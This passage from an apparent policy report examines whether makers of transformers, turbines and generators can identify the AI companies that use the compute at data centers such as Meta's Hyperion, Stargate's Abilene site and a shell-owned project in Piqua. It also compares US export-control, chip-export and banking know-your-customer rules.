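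In March 2026 Meta and Entergy agreed on seven more gas plants, which would bring the total to ten. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) reported that Meta would pay for all ten. Despite the headline, Meta would not be the buyer of record for the turbines if Entergy builds these plants as it is building the first three. The new electricity customer is Evest LLC, a different Meta subsidiary from Laidley, according to *Judge sends Meta subpoena fight to full Public Service Commission* (WWNO, 2026). Searching the records for Laidley would therefore reveal only the first part of Hyperion's power supply.

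The commission is due to vote on the seven plants on 16 December 2026, but opponents have asked a court to stop the vote (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*). In August the commission threw out a judge's ruling that would have forced Meta to hand over documentation of its power needs and its job forecasts (WRKF, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). The public therefore knows that Meta is the compute end user at Hyperion, but not much about its plans there.

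### Abilene: a famous user and an obscure buyer

OpenAI is widely known to use the computing power at Abilene, but it is harder to find out who bought the equipment. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, the $500 billion building programme associated with OpenAI. Accounts usually say that Lancium controls the land, Crusoe develops the buildings, Oracle rents them, and OpenAI uses the computing power that Oracle provides. The public evidence about equipment orders directly concerns only Crusoe.

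That evidence comes largely from Hunterbrook Media's *Buried in Stargate's Permits*, which examines a Texas air permit from January 2026. The permit lists 62 emergency generators totaling roughly 170 MW. Of these, 34 are branded Caterpillar and 28 are branded Baudouin, a French engine maker owned by the Chinese group Weichai. The entity on the permit is Abilene DC 1, LLC.

Baudouin makes engines, which another company has to package into complete generators. The permit does not name that company. Hunterbrook found only two companies that supply U.S. data centers with Baudouin-powered generators: IGSA Power, a fairly small Mexican manufacturer, and Generac, an American company best known for household generators.

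Hunterbrook concluded that IGSA might be supplying at least some of the 28 units, although the subtitle of its report describes the engine as one that almost nobody sells "Except Generac". A representative at IGSA's Texas office recognised Crusoe's name and mentioned an order in connection with "Abilene DC3, DC4, DC8", labels that resemble the name on the permit. Another employee referred the reporters to Network Environments, which may be an intermediary. Hunterbrook also argued that later Stargate sites would need a producer of Generac's size.

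The Generac part of the story calls for caution because Hunterbrook's affiliated investment fund had bet on Generac's shares. The permit shows Baudouin engines, and two phone calls suggest an IGSA order, but neither establishes that Generac has sold a generator to this campus.

If the inference about IGSA is right, each seller in the chain would have had a different name in its files:

| Seller | Probable name on its order | What else it probably knew |
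|---|---|---|
| Baudouin | IGSA | The engine model and quantity |
| IGSA | A Crusoe company or an intermediary | The site and the building numbers |
| The intermediary, if there was one | A Crusoe company | The site and the building numbers |

OpenAI did not have to appear in any of these files, but that hardly mattered for IGSA, because the user was public before the generators were delivered. Hunterbrook had published drone footage of the campus five months before its report on the generators, and aerial pictures from February 2026 showed the space for the generators still empty. Anyone at IGSA who had an order naming Abilene could have looked up the user. It was harder for Baudouin to identify the user, because an engine sold to a packager may go into a generator for a hospital or a factory.

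The permit lists the location, the number of machines and the brand, but not the seller. IGSA's order file would show the seller and buyer, and possibly the building. An official who had both could match them by the number of machines, even if he didn't recognize the buyer's name.

It is unclear who bought the gas turbines. The footage showed machines from GE Vernova and Caterpillar beside eight computing halls, but Hunterbrook does not name the buyer. Crusoe is an obvious candidate because it designs power supplies along with its buildings. A contractor or a specialist power company could also have bought them, and their presence on the site doesn't show which one did.

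Generac's sales suggest that developers are often the named buyers of data center generators. Its chief executive, Aaron Jagdfeld, told analysts that a $400 million backlog of these generators came almost entirely from colocation companies and developers, while two hyperscalers were still testing the product. Most of the buyers in that backlog would therefore be companies that rent space to others.

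### Piqua: a name chosen to reveal nothing

Utilities and developers are named on orders because they do part of the work, but J5 LLC, the company behind a proposed $1 billion data center in Piqua, Ohio, seems to exist largely to keep another company from being named. The city commission approved a tax abatement for the 600-acre project in November 2025, when residents knew only of J5. City officials had signed a nondisclosure agreement that prevented them from naming its owner.

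Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* identified Meta as the probable owner months later. J5's annual filing in Nevada gives its address as 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, a building at Meta's headquarters, and lists David Kling as manager. A 2021 securities filing shows a David Kling as deputy general counsel of Facebook, as Meta was then called. Meta did not respond to Hunterbrook's request for comment.

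Together, the address and the manager are strong evidence. Hunterbrook also cites weaker evidence, that Pamela Gregorski signed registrations for J5 and for several confirmed Meta companies, including Laidley. Gregorski works for a corporate services firm, and Hunterbrook found 78 companies that list her as an officer, only six of them linked to data centers. Four of those six are confirmed Meta companies, which suggests, but falls far short of proving, that the other two also belong to Meta.

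No equipment order for Piqua is public. If J5 had ordered chillers in its own name, the manufacturer's file would have shown J5 and a delivery address in Piqua. Unlike the Holly Ridge address, this one would have led only to news stories about a mysterious developer. To learn more, the manufacturer would have had to find one line in another state's corporate register or ask J5, which might not have answered.

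Hatchbo LLC, the other company on Gregorski's list without a confirmed parent, does have an equipment contract. In February 2026 it agreed to rent 500 MW of power equipment, enough for nearly 400,000 H100 chips, for ten years from Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a former oilfield services company that also supplies turbines to Elon Musk's xAI. The securities filing describes Hatchbo as an affiliate of an unnamed "investment grade, global technology company". Hunterbrook found no confirmation that this unnamed company is Meta.

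A manufacturer that sells a turbine to Solaris for this contract would record Solaris as the buyer. Solaris would have a rental agreement with Hatchbo, and it very likely knows the name of Hatchbo's parent, since it described the parent's credit rating and line of business. If it does, it has chosen, or promised, not to publish the name, which is two contracts away from the manufacturer. The location is also unclear. Hatchbo has registered in Arkansas, but state officials told Hunterbrook that it did not appear to have applied for any data center permits there.

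Companies have ordinary business reasons for this secrecy. Quartz reports that Walt Disney Productions used dummy companies in the 1960s to buy more than 27,000 acres in Florida at an average of $182 an acre. Local land prices rose more than tenfold once people learned who the buyer was. A data center developer faces the same risk and may also want to keep rivals from bidding for neighbouring land. In Arkansas, two companies with the same manager, Willowbend Capital and Forgelight Ventures, fronted for projects that turned out to be Google's, and Willowbend submitted the permit applications.

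Once a developer owns the land it needs, it has less reason to use secrecy to keep the price down, but secrecy can continue for other reasons. The tenant at Beacon Point is unnamed even though it rents its building and has no land purchase to negotiate. It may not want competitors to know how much computing capacity it will have or when.

Buyers may order heavy equipment before or after the compute user's name becomes public. In Laidley's case, the public learned of Meta's involvement in the same year that Entergy began buying. A transformer maker that recorded "customer confidential" in October 2024 could have changed the entry to "Meta" before Christmas if anyone had asked it to check again.

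### Orders without a tenant

Atlas Energy Solutions, a company with roots in the Texas oilfields, has signed an $840 million framework agreement with Caterpillar for about 1.4 GW of behind-the-meter generation through 2029. Power Magazine's *Full Throttle* presents the deal as part of data centers' move away from relying on utilities, but does not name a data center that will use the equipment. If all 1.4 GW went to AI, it could run about a million H100s.

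Caterpillar knows its customer is Atlas, because the two have a signed agreement under which Caterpillar can expect a series of orders. Atlas may have customers in mind for the first deliveries, but it could truthfully say that it has not decided where machines due in 2029 will go, and Caterpillar would learn nothing more by asking a stricter question.

The timing problem is smaller when the buyer orders equipment for a particular campus. Power Magazine also reports that the equipment maker Babcock & Wilcox will supply 1.2 GW of gas-fired boilers and steam turbines to Base Electron under a $2.4 billion contract. The power is for the AI campuses of Applied Digital, a data center developer. Babcock & Wilcox can name both the buyer of record and the developer, but it may not be able to name every tenant, because some may sign leases only after the boilers are on order.

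Even a manufacturer that joins a project as a partner may be unable to name the user. The power producer NRG Energy is developing more than 5 GW of gas plants with GE Vernova and the construction firm Kiewit, in a joint venture meant to meet growing demand from data centers. GE Vernova works directly with the buyer, but until the venture has sold the electricity, there is no data center to name on a know-your-customer form.

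Entergy's bulk purchases also separate the equipment buyer from the compute user. Entergy (2025) linked its extra 4.5 GW of power plant equipment to a growing list of "potential data center customers", some of whom may never sign a contract.

Even if the compute user is known when the equipment is ordered, that user can change later. At Hyperion, the gas plants are expected to last 30 years and the first electricity contract runs for 15, but Meta's leases on the buildings have an initial term of only four years. According to Miller's filing, Meta could leave as early as 2033. It would then owe the venture a payment, up to a cap, if the campus had lost enough value.

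If Meta left, the owners could look for another tenant or sell the campus. Hand told the commission that Laidley would remain bound by the electricity contract for the full 15 years. A different AI company could therefore move in while Laidley kept receiving the bills and Entergy kept running the same turbines. Nobody would need to order another turbine or large transformer, so no new sale would prompt the manufacturers to update their records. Entergy might notice, because its settlement with the commission requires regular reports on Meta's electricity use and billing.

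Tenant turnover is a stronger objection to a one-time check than the absence of a tenant at the start. An official will notice if a developer with no tenant leaves the box empty, but a form naming a tenant that moved out years ago looks complete.

### Why the name is missing

A manufacturer could write "end user unknown" on its form for any of these projects. It may not have asked a utility that would have told it, a special-purpose company may have refused to name the user, or the buyer may not have known. An official can't tell from the form which of these happened, and this matters because only a refusal suggests that a legal power to demand the name would help.

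Several of these causes can affect the same project, at once or in turn. Entergy bought turbines for Hyperion because its business is building power plants, and for a time confidentiality also kept the name of its customer, Meta, from the public. If Meta leaves in the 2030s, the same turbines will serve a user whom neither Entergy nor the manufacturer could have named in 2024.

| Cause | What the order file shows | Who knows the compute end user at that moment | Examples | What could supply the name |
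|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary division of labour | The utility, contractor or packager that does part of the work | The buyer, or a company one or two contracts further on | Entergy's purchases for Hyperion; probably the Baudouin generators at Abilene | A question to the buyer, or a search for the delivery address |
| Commercial secrecy | A special-purpose company, or the firm that rents equipment to it | The hidden company and those who have promised not to name it | J5 in Piqua; Hatchbo; Laidley until November 2024 | A legal power to demand the name, or a revealing line in a public filing |
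| Timing | A buyer that has no tenant yet, or a tenant that has since left | Nobody, until a tenant signs a lease | Later deliveries under the Atlas agreement; Hyperion if Meta leaves | A further report when a tenant signs or changes |

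## What can a supplier learn from the order itself?

An engineer designing a transformer or a gas turbine needs to know the voltage and the size of the load, and the haulage company needs an address. By the time the equipment runs, the manufacturer has usually learned where it is and roughly what it serves. No stage of the work requires knowing the compute end user, whose AI models will run on the power, so the manufacturer records that name only by chance or because somebody asks.

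### A large transformer, from inquiry to commissioning

Manufacturers build large transformers to order. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) gives an industry figure of about 1.3 units per design. Before an order, the utility vets the manufacturer, the reverse of a KYC check. It audits the factory and quality control, sometimes for years, and only approved manufacturers may bid. Each then designs a transformer to the utility's specification. The bid also covers services such as transport, installation and warranty, so the winner stays involved after the transformer leaves the factory.

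Every transformer specification gives a rating in megavolt-amperes (MVA, roughly equal to megawatts here) and the voltages on both sides in kilovolts (kV). The rating is the maximum load the transformer can carry, which may be well above its actual load. For example, a site that needs 100 MVA might order three 50 MVA units so that it can keep running at full load if one fails. Adding up the ratings would then overestimate the site's load by 50%.

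A supplier may not be able to tell what a transformer is for from its voltages alone. The Sabine River Authority of Texas' *Specification for Generator Step-Up Power Transformer* (2021) describes two transformers that link 13.8 kV with 138 kV. The bidders knew that these were for a power plant because the specification mentions a hydroelectric station. A substation that supplies a town or a data center could use much the same voltages.

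Technical standards don't identify an order for a data center either. BSI, the British standards body, publishes a general standard for power transformers that lists separate standards for units serving wind turbines, railways and direct-current power lines, but none for data centers. An order that cites one of those separate standards reveals the transformer's purpose.

Some buyers specify nearly everything except the site. Middle Tennessee Electric's *2029–2031 Blanket Power Transformer Design and Construction Specifications RFP* (2025) invites bids for six to nine substation transformers. The utility specified the shade of grey paint and the brand of the pressure relays, but left the delivery addresses to be provided later.

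Middle Tennessee Electric also gave bidders no short-circuit data for any particular site. These data show how much current the grid can push through a fault at a given spot, so a precise figure would narrow down the location. The utility instead asked for transformers that can survive a fault on a grid of unlimited strength. It can install them anywhere on its network, so bidders can't learn the location from this requirement.

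One formula in the tender hints at how hard the transformers will work. The utility compares bids on this basis, with the lowest total the most attractive:

E = 1.18P + 3578L + 7155N + 1342A

P is the price, and L, N and A are losses in kilowatts. L, the load loss, occurs when the transformer carries current, N occurs whenever it is switched on, and A comes from its cooling equipment. Load losses grow with the square of the current, so at 71% of the rated current they are about half of their full value (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The utility gives L half the weight of N, which would fit a transformer that runs at about 71% of the rating at which the manufacturer states the losses. This estimate is rough, because utilities also consider the cost of covering losses at peak times. The weighting would not reveal a data center either, because a site with spare transformers runs each of them well below its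 rating, even if its servers draw power steadily.

A buyer of equipment for AI chips has a better reason to describe the load, because equipment chosen without that information may be unsuited to the job. According to Hitachi Energy's *Q&A Summary* (2025), from an investor event, the processors in an AI data center start and stop in parallel, causing bursts of demand that strain electrical equipment inside and outside the site. The load data can therefore show that a site will run AI chips, but not which company's, since any AI company's chips could cause such bursts.

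A supplier can hardly avoid learning the location by the time of delivery. A large transformer can weigh 410 tons, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Middle Tennessee Electric makes the manufacturer responsible for inspecting the site, unloading the transformer and giving the driver exact directions. The utility must also be able to track the transformer by GPS during the journey.

The manufacturer then has two weeks to assemble and test the transformer on site. Some of these tests repeat factory tests to check that nothing shifted in transit. A crew that spends several days beside a row of server halls will have a good idea of the load, even if nobody writes it down. The warranty runs for five years after the tests, and during that time the manufacturer deals with the utility's maintenance staff.

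The table applies these steps to a custom transformer for a substation that serves one data center. The entries are judgements based on the procurement documents.

| Step | What the manufacturer needs | Location | Size of load | Type of load | Occupant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Rating | No | Upper limit | Little | No |
| Inquiry | Voltages | Only the kind of grid | Rough range | Little | No |
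| Design | Short-circuit data | Part of a grid, unless the buyer specifies the worst case | No | No | No |
| Design | Load behaviour | No | Yes | Often, for AI chips | No |
| Design | Redundancy | No | Corrects the upper limit | A user that cannot tolerate outages | No |
| Design | Site drawings | Usually | Often | Often | Only if a drawing carries the name |
| Delivery | Route and unloading plan | Yes | No | No | No |
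| Commissioning | Acceptance tests | Yes | Little | Whatever the crew sees | Perhaps, if the tenant's engineers attend |
| Afterwards | Warranty contact | Yes | No | No | The owner or operator, seldom the tenant |

### An on-site gas turbine

The manufacturer of an on-site turbine can learn more about the load, because the turbine powers one site rather than a shared grid. The first conversation is about what the turbine has to do. *The Gigawatt Era* (Bigica, 2026) quotes Ihab Chaaban, who handles data center business at GE Vernova, on how the company matches turbines to their intended use. For a site waiting for a grid connection, GE Vernova recommends aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines and start quickly. For continuous supply, it recommends heavy-duty turbines in a combined-cycle plant, which uses the exhaust heat to generate more power. To get useful advice, a buyer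 has to explain when the grid connection is due and what the turbines will do afterwards.

The plan may also reveal how large the campus will become. Richard Reisig, a managing director at Siemens Energy, told Bigica that hyperscalers often want tailored, modular systems that they can install quickly and expand over time. A manufacturer that designs the first phase to accommodate later ones learns the site's intended size years before the full site can be photographed.

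Scarcity gives the manufacturer another reason to ask questions. Siemens Energy favours projects that are ready and financed, Reisig said. Checking the financing could plausibly reveal the tenant's name, since a developer may struggle to finance a building that nobody has agreed to rent. But Reisig does not mention leases, and a developer could prove it has financing with a bank letter that omits the tenant's name.

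Turbine manufacturers also stay in contact with the site for longer than transformer manufacturers do. In GE Vernova's *4Q & Full Year 2025 Financial Results & Outlook* (2026), the chief financial officer mentions the service contract that comes with a new heavy-duty turbine. Hitachi Energy says that transformers need little maintenance, although their owners monitor them closely because a failure without a spare can cause years of disruption. It adds that data center customers, unlike traditional utilities, typically do not want to do the servicing themselves.

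A service contract may bring the manufacturer back to a data center regularly and, in some cases, give it operating data. Baker and colleagues suggest power meters inside AI data centers as one way to check whether the declared computing accounts for the electricity used. A turbine's output would be a much cruder measurement because it includes power for cooling and combines the use of all the tenants on a campus. It might show that a site had become busier, but someone would still have to tell the manufacturer about a change of tenant.

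After a resale, the manufacturer's records can name the wrong company. Bigica reports that in June 2026 Hallador Energy bought 460 MW of unused Siemens turbines from Energy World Corporation. The turbines first went through Siemens' American business for refurbishment, which gave Siemens a chance to record the new owner. Siemens might not have had that chance if the buyer had used an independent workshop.

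### When the destination comes later

Middle Tennessee Electric asked for bids by November 2025 on transformers for 2029 to 2031. The utility may not choose the substations for some of the units until five or six years after the bid. It also reserved the right to change the locations within its service territory, so any location it gives the winning manufacturer early on might change.

The tender includes a standard form from the U.S. Department of Agriculture in which each bidder declares that it "has become informed as to the location" of the work. The form is designed for a single project, and bidders have to sign it even though the substation does not have a location yet. Their declarations are therefore inaccurate, though nobody intends to mislead. A KYC form that required the final destination of every transformer at the time of order could collect many similarly inaccurate declarations.

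The same manufacturer must inspect the site before delivery, so a form due at shipment would include a real address. Other buyers can give an address from the start. One tender on BidNet Direct, a public tender site, is for a single transformer of up to 25 MVA, to be delivered beside a numbered property in Waterville, Washington.

An exact address still doesn't show what a utility substation serves. Middle Tennessee Electric's transformers lower the voltage to about 13 or 26 kV, which utilities use to distribute power locally. Their output might go to houses, shops and a data center, and the mix can change without any work on the transformer. It's easier to tell what a substation serves when the utility builds it for one campus. The manufacturer may learn from the drawings whether the substation serves only one campus or other customers too, or may learn this only when the crew arrives.

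When customers buy in bulk, the supplier may learn some of this information at delivery rather than from the order. Hitachi Energy described a framework agreement for more than 20,000 transformers over eight years. The company knows exactly what to build and can order materials up to six years ahead, though it "may not always know when or where" the units will go. But data center customers want closer contact with the company than utilities do, according to Latitude Media's *How Hitachi became a speed to power company*. A data center customer that buys in bulk may therefore tell the manufacturer more about its plans but include less information in the order itself.

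A supplier learns the least from orders for stock units. Manufacturers seldom keep large power transformers in stock, because a unit built for one customer rarely suits another. Smaller distribution transformers are more interchangeable, and the U.S. Department of Energy notes that utilities often hold spares. Data centers also use these smaller units, as GE Vernova pointed out when it bought the transformer maker Prolec. If the buyer has a standard unit delivered to a warehouse, the manufacturer knows the delivery address and the unit's rating but not the load it will serve. The manufacturer also may not send a crew when the unit goes into service.

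### A known site without a known user

In July 2026 Hitachi Energy (2026) announced an order for a 110 kV grid connection to a new data center in Frankfurt, Germany. The press release names the developer, Kauri CAB Digital Infrastructure, and links the project to growing demand from AI. It does not name a tenant or operator.

The announcement doesn't identify the plot either, because Kauri CAB has more than one site in the region. Greenberg Traurig (2026), a law firm that advised the developer, reported that the developer had bought a site of about 55,000 square metres in Hochheim am Main. A few days later, IREI's *BlackRock Real Estate, Kauri CAB Digital Infrastructure form JV* (2026) reported a joint venture to build a data center in nearby Karben. The Karben site has 50 MVA of grid capacity, enough for somewhat under 40,000 H100 chips, and full power is due in the second quarter of 2027.

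Hitachi Energy's project could be at either of these sites or at another. The company must know which, since a grid connection is built for a specific location. If the project is at Karben, the joint venture may be the buyer of record, even though the press release mentions only Kauri CAB. It is unclear whether the developer had a tenant in July, or whether Hitachi Energy would have known.

A manufacturer may know more than its order files contain. In October 2025 Hitachi Energy told investors that it was working with OpenAI on grid connections and transformers for very large data centers, and closely with all the major hyperscalers. If a developer then ordered a transformer for one of those sites, the contract would name the developer but not OpenAI, even though a Hitachi Energy engineer might have spent months discussing the site with OpenAI's staff. An official who asked only for a copy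 of the order would not learn of OpenAI's involvement. Whether the engineer could tell an official would depend on the confidentiality terms and on any legal duty to answer.

### How manufacturers sort orders by use

Manufacturers already classify some of their orders by use, because investors want to know how much they sell to data centers. On GE Vernova's January 2026 results call, the chief executive said that more than $2 billion of the company's 2025 grid equipment orders were "signed directly for data centers". The chief financial officer separately mentioned substation orders that were "partially to support data center growth".

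It is not clear who in the company decides which orders count as data center orders, or on what evidence. A hyperscaler's name would be enough, but when the customer is a contractor or a developer, somebody must have looked at the project. This suggests that the sales staff know the intended use often enough to produce a total every quarter.

Other companies use different categories. Siemens, which is separate from Siemens Energy, reported about €6 billion of data center orders over nine months but gave no customer names or site locations, according to BTW Media. Siemens Energy gives one combined figure for data center operators and Middle Eastern customers, so a data center in Abu Dhabi would belong in both groups. These categories are good enough for investors, but an official could not add the companies' figures together.

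A reporting duty might also change how staff label orders. Investors currently reward a large data center business, so salespeople have a reason to count a doubtful order as a data center order. If that label meant extra forms and awkward questions for the customer, they would have a reason to leave it off. The existing totals show that manufacturers can record the use of their equipment, but they may overstate how many orders would carry the label under a legal duty.

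### An invented example

Suppose a manufacturer receives 200 orders in a year for equipment large enough to serve a data center. All the numbers here are invented. Utilities place 120 of the orders, contractors and developers place 50, and data center operators place 30. Data centers will use the equipment from 20 of the utility orders, 35 of the contractor and developer orders, and all 30 of the operator orders, for a total of 85.

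An official who sees only the buyers' names can identify the operators' 30 orders, or 35% of the 85. That assumes the operators buy under recognisable names; the official would miss an order from a company like Laidley. Flagging every order from a contractor or developer as well would catch another 35 data center orders, along with 15 for factories, hospitals or other projects.

Now suppose the manufacturer asks every buyer where the equipment will go and what it will power. If contractors and developers answer correctly, the official can identify 65 of the 85 data center orders, or 76%, and rule out the other 15 orders from those buyers. The example assumes that utilities cannot say which units will serve data centers, so the remaining 20 data center orders stay hidden among the utilities' 120 orders.

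The result depends heavily on how many utility orders serve data centers. The table's last column doubles that number to 40 and leaves everything else unchanged.

| | 20 utility orders serve data centers | 40 utility orders serve data centers |
|---|---|---|
| All data center orders | 85 | 105 |
| Identified from the buyer's name | 30 (35%) | 30 (29%) |
| Identified after asking for destination and use | 65 (76%) | 65 (62%) |
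| Orders that name a tenant | 0 | 0 |

The official would receive the same 65 records in both cases and could not tell from them whether 20 or 40 orders were missing. If utilities could supply the answer for half of the original 20 missing orders, the share would rise to 75 of 85, or 88%.

None of these records names a tenant, because the manufacturer asked only about the building. An operator that runs its own models would leave the same record as one that rents its whole site to an AI company.

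## How far must a seller look past its customer under existing rules?

A government could require equipment makers to ask for the name of the data center's tenant. Sellers in several trades already have to find out something about the party behind their customer. The strictness of such a duty depends on what the seller must know about that party and what excuses the seller for not knowing it.

Of the rules compared here, only US export controls apply to makers of transformers and turbines, and they mainly cover sales abroad. The rules on banks, opioids and company ownership have other purposes, so they serve only as comparisons.

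### The end user of an exported transformer

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which exports need a licence. A licence application can name several parties, and BIS (2000) and Part 772 of the Export Administration Regulations define each one in the same way. Suppose an American factory sells a large transformer to a Malaysian utility, which will use it to power a campus leased to an AI company.

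| Term | Definition in brief | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purchaser | The party abroad that agrees to buy the item for delivery to the ultimate consignee | The utility, or an EPC contractor that buys for it |
| Intermediate consignee | An agent that takes possession of the item in order to deliver it | A freight forwarder |
| Ultimate consignee | The principal party abroad that receives the item, which cannot be a forwarder or other intermediary | The utility |
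| End-user | The party abroad that receives the item and ultimately uses it | The utility |

The AI company does not belong in the table because it receives electricity, and an end user has to receive the transformer itself. If "ultimately uses" were read loosely enough to include the AI company, it would also include every household on the same substation. A utility that named itself as the end user would very probably be legally correct, and the manufacturer would have no reason to ask further.

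The answer may differ for equipment closer to the chips. A tenant that runs its own cooling plant arguably receives and uses the chillers, so a truthful form might name the tenant. But if the tenant rents out its chips, it would still not be the end user of the compute.

An ordinary transformer is unlikely to need a licence for most destinations, so many sales of power equipment would involve no licence application. The exporter usually still has to file a shipment record, which names the ultimate consignee "as known at the time of export". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Who Is the Ultimate Consignee?* (2023) covers the case where a foreign distributor refuses to name its customers to an American seller for competitive reasons. The seller shows due diligence by asking, but can accept the refusal and report the distributor as the ultimate consignee.

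The seller must also mark the distributor as a "reseller/distributor" in the record, so an official can see that the goods will probably be resold. If the distributor reveals its customers' country but not their names, the seller reports the country. A form for power equipment could use a similar code to distinguish a transformer that a utility has not yet assigned to a site from one whose buyer declined to answer.

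### What an exporter may take on trust

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance (*Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*), an exporter that sees nothing suspicious generally has no duty to "go behind" what the customer has told it. The exporter can rely on the customer's statements and repeat them in its own filings.

That changes if the exporter sees a red flag, meaning an abnormal circumstance that suggests an improper use, user or destination. BIS gives 29 examples, one of which it has suspended. They include a customer who is reluctant to describe the end use, a customer who turns down routine installation, vague delivery dates, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. An exporter that sees a red flag has to inquire. If the explanation is satisfactory, the exporter can proceed. Otherwise it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS.

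An exporter that ignores a red flag risks being found to have had "knowledge" of a violation. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that knowledge includes having reason to know something and being aware that it is highly probable. In July 2025 an exporter accepted a $140 million penalty in the first settlement to rest on this wider meaning. Morgan Lewis also warns that a customer's signed statement about the end use may not overcome a red flag.

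However, many of the red flags on the list are normal in the power equipment trade. Middle Tennessee Electric invited bids for transformers without saying where it would put them, and turbine buyers reserve factory slots before they have permits. An exporter that received such orders from abroad could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. It could conclude the same about an order from a contractor, since buying equipment is a large part of a contractor's job.

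One red flag comes closer to the problem of hidden end users. It applies to items that the supplier would ordinarily customise or install for the end user, and it arises when the ultimate owner or user is uncertain. BIS gives the example of chip-making equipment ordered by a distributor that has no factory. A large transformer is also custom-built, and the manufacturer's crew assembles it on site, so an order from a trading company that owns no grid should raise the same doubt. But the trading company could resolve it by naming the utility that will own or use the transformer, and the exporter would not need to learn anything about the data center.

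In the guidance, BIS also tells exporters not to "self-blind", or cut off information that would normally reach them. For example, a company should not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. A company may also be liable for what a single employee knows, so BIS advises firms to make sure this knowledge reaches senior staff.

This part of the guidance would work well for data centers. If a reporting duty included a ban on self-blinding, a company such as Hitachi Energy would have to report what its engineers had learned from working with OpenAI as well as what was in the order file. It would not have to investigate beyond what its staff already knew.

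### Looking through to the user of the chips

BIS expects much more of companies that sell AI chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) advises sellers to get a certificate from each new customer identifying all parties to the sale, including the end user, and describing the intended use. A customer that plans to resell the chips should name the next buyer.

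If the customer rents out computing power, it should attest that it isn't providing chips to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also suggests a flow-down clause, in which the customer agrees to follow the export rules and to impose them on its own customers.

BIS also recommends that chip sellers ask the data center to confirm in writing that it has the infrastructure to run the servers. It treats a site that can't confirm it has enough power, cooling or space as a red flag, presumably because the chips may be going somewhere else. It advises extra scrutiny of sites that can run more than 10 MW of such servers. Transformer makers have no matching duty to ask about chips.

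Most of this is advice, but BIS has made similar information a condition of favourable treatment for some sales to China. It used to presume that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it considers these applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions. The exporter must obtain a description of the receiving company's KYC procedures and list the intended remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China and Russia.

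If an exporter can't provide the certifications, its application falls back under the earlier presumption of refusal, so an exporter that doesn't know enough to certify will probably lose the sale. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year, few enough that officials have a realistic chance of reading the lists of users.

In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to companies that use chips remotely. Since 2009 it had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore go to a third country to rent chips that it would have needed a licence to import. BIS (2026) said the new rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

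An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing speed. An H100 has just under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. They would draw roughly 1 MW, far less than a large AI campus uses.

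This test depends on whom the data center serves rather than who owns it, so it comes closer than the other rules to identifying the compute end user. According to Morrison Foerster, if a data center begins to serve Chinese-headquartered customers above the threshold after the chips arrive, that change can also require a licence, even if the chips have changed hands by then. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days to get one.

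The rule still applies only if the exporter has "knowledge" at the time of the sale, so not knowing could in principle excuse it. But under the 2025 guidance, it is a red flag if a cloud company can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. The exporter would therefore have to resolve that doubt before selling, whereas an exporter that only has to file a shipment record can accept a distributor's refusal to name its customers.

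The November rule covers chips and related hardware, software and technology but not transformers. Older "catch-all" controls might also cover power equipment, because they apply to any item under US export jurisdiction if the exporter knows that it is for certain weapons or military-intelligence purposes. In 2025 BIS warned that these controls may cover chips and other "commodities" if a data center will use them to train AI models for such purposes on behalf of companies from arms-embargoed countries.

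Read broadly, that could include an American chiller. But BIS's examples are chips and servers, and a chiller maker would have to know both who was training the model and what the model was for.

### Sales inside the United States

Most of these rules do not apply to a transformer that a factory in Virginia sells to a utility in Louisiana. The rules define the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end user as parties abroad, so a domestic sale has none of them. The factory doesn't apply for an export licence or file an export record, and export law doesn't require it to collect a statement about the end use.

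Exports do not routinely require a signed statement either. For destinations other than China, licence applicants need the eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* only for certain major defence equipment.

American manufacturers have some duties in domestic sales. They can't sell goods that they know the buyer will export illegally, and US sanctions prohibit dealings with listed people and companies at home as well as abroad. Neither duty requires the seller of a transformer for Louisiana to ask who will use the computing power. BIS advises chip sellers to seek end-user certificates from domestic customers, presumably because somebody could smuggle the chips out later, which would be difficult with a 400-ton transformer.

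Many large transformers in the United States are imported, and the manufacturer's country may have its own export rules. Under those rules, an American utility would be a foreign party. If they defined "end user" as BIS does, the end user would again be the utility.

### Banks and their customers' customers

Suppose a bank in Kenya wants to send dollars for its customers but has no branch in New York. It can open an account at a New York bank, which becomes its correspondent bank. The New York bank may know little about the Kenyan bank's customers beyond what the payment messages contain.

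The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, addressed this problem in its *Guidance on Correspondent Banking Services* (2016). Under its standards, the New York bank has to examine the Kenyan bank's business, its reputation, its controls against money laundering and how well its regulators supervise it, but generally doesn't have to run its own checks on each of the Kenyan bank's customers. The New York bank also monitors the payments. If one looks unusual, it asks the Kenyan bank about that payment and, if necessary, the customer behind it.

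FATF issued the guidance because banks had been ending correspondent relationships, sometimes with whole regions, partly because they thought regulators expected them to know their customers' customers. Checking every depositor of every foreign bank would have been very expensive. FATF could allow the New York bank to do less because the Kenyan bank has its own legal duty to identify its depositors.

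A transformer maker that checks only the utility can't rely on the utility having a similar duty. Entergy found out who was behind Laidley because it wanted a guaranty that Meta would pay, not because a KYC rule required it. The banking model would work for power equipment only if utilities and other intermediaries had a duty to identify the end user of the compute.

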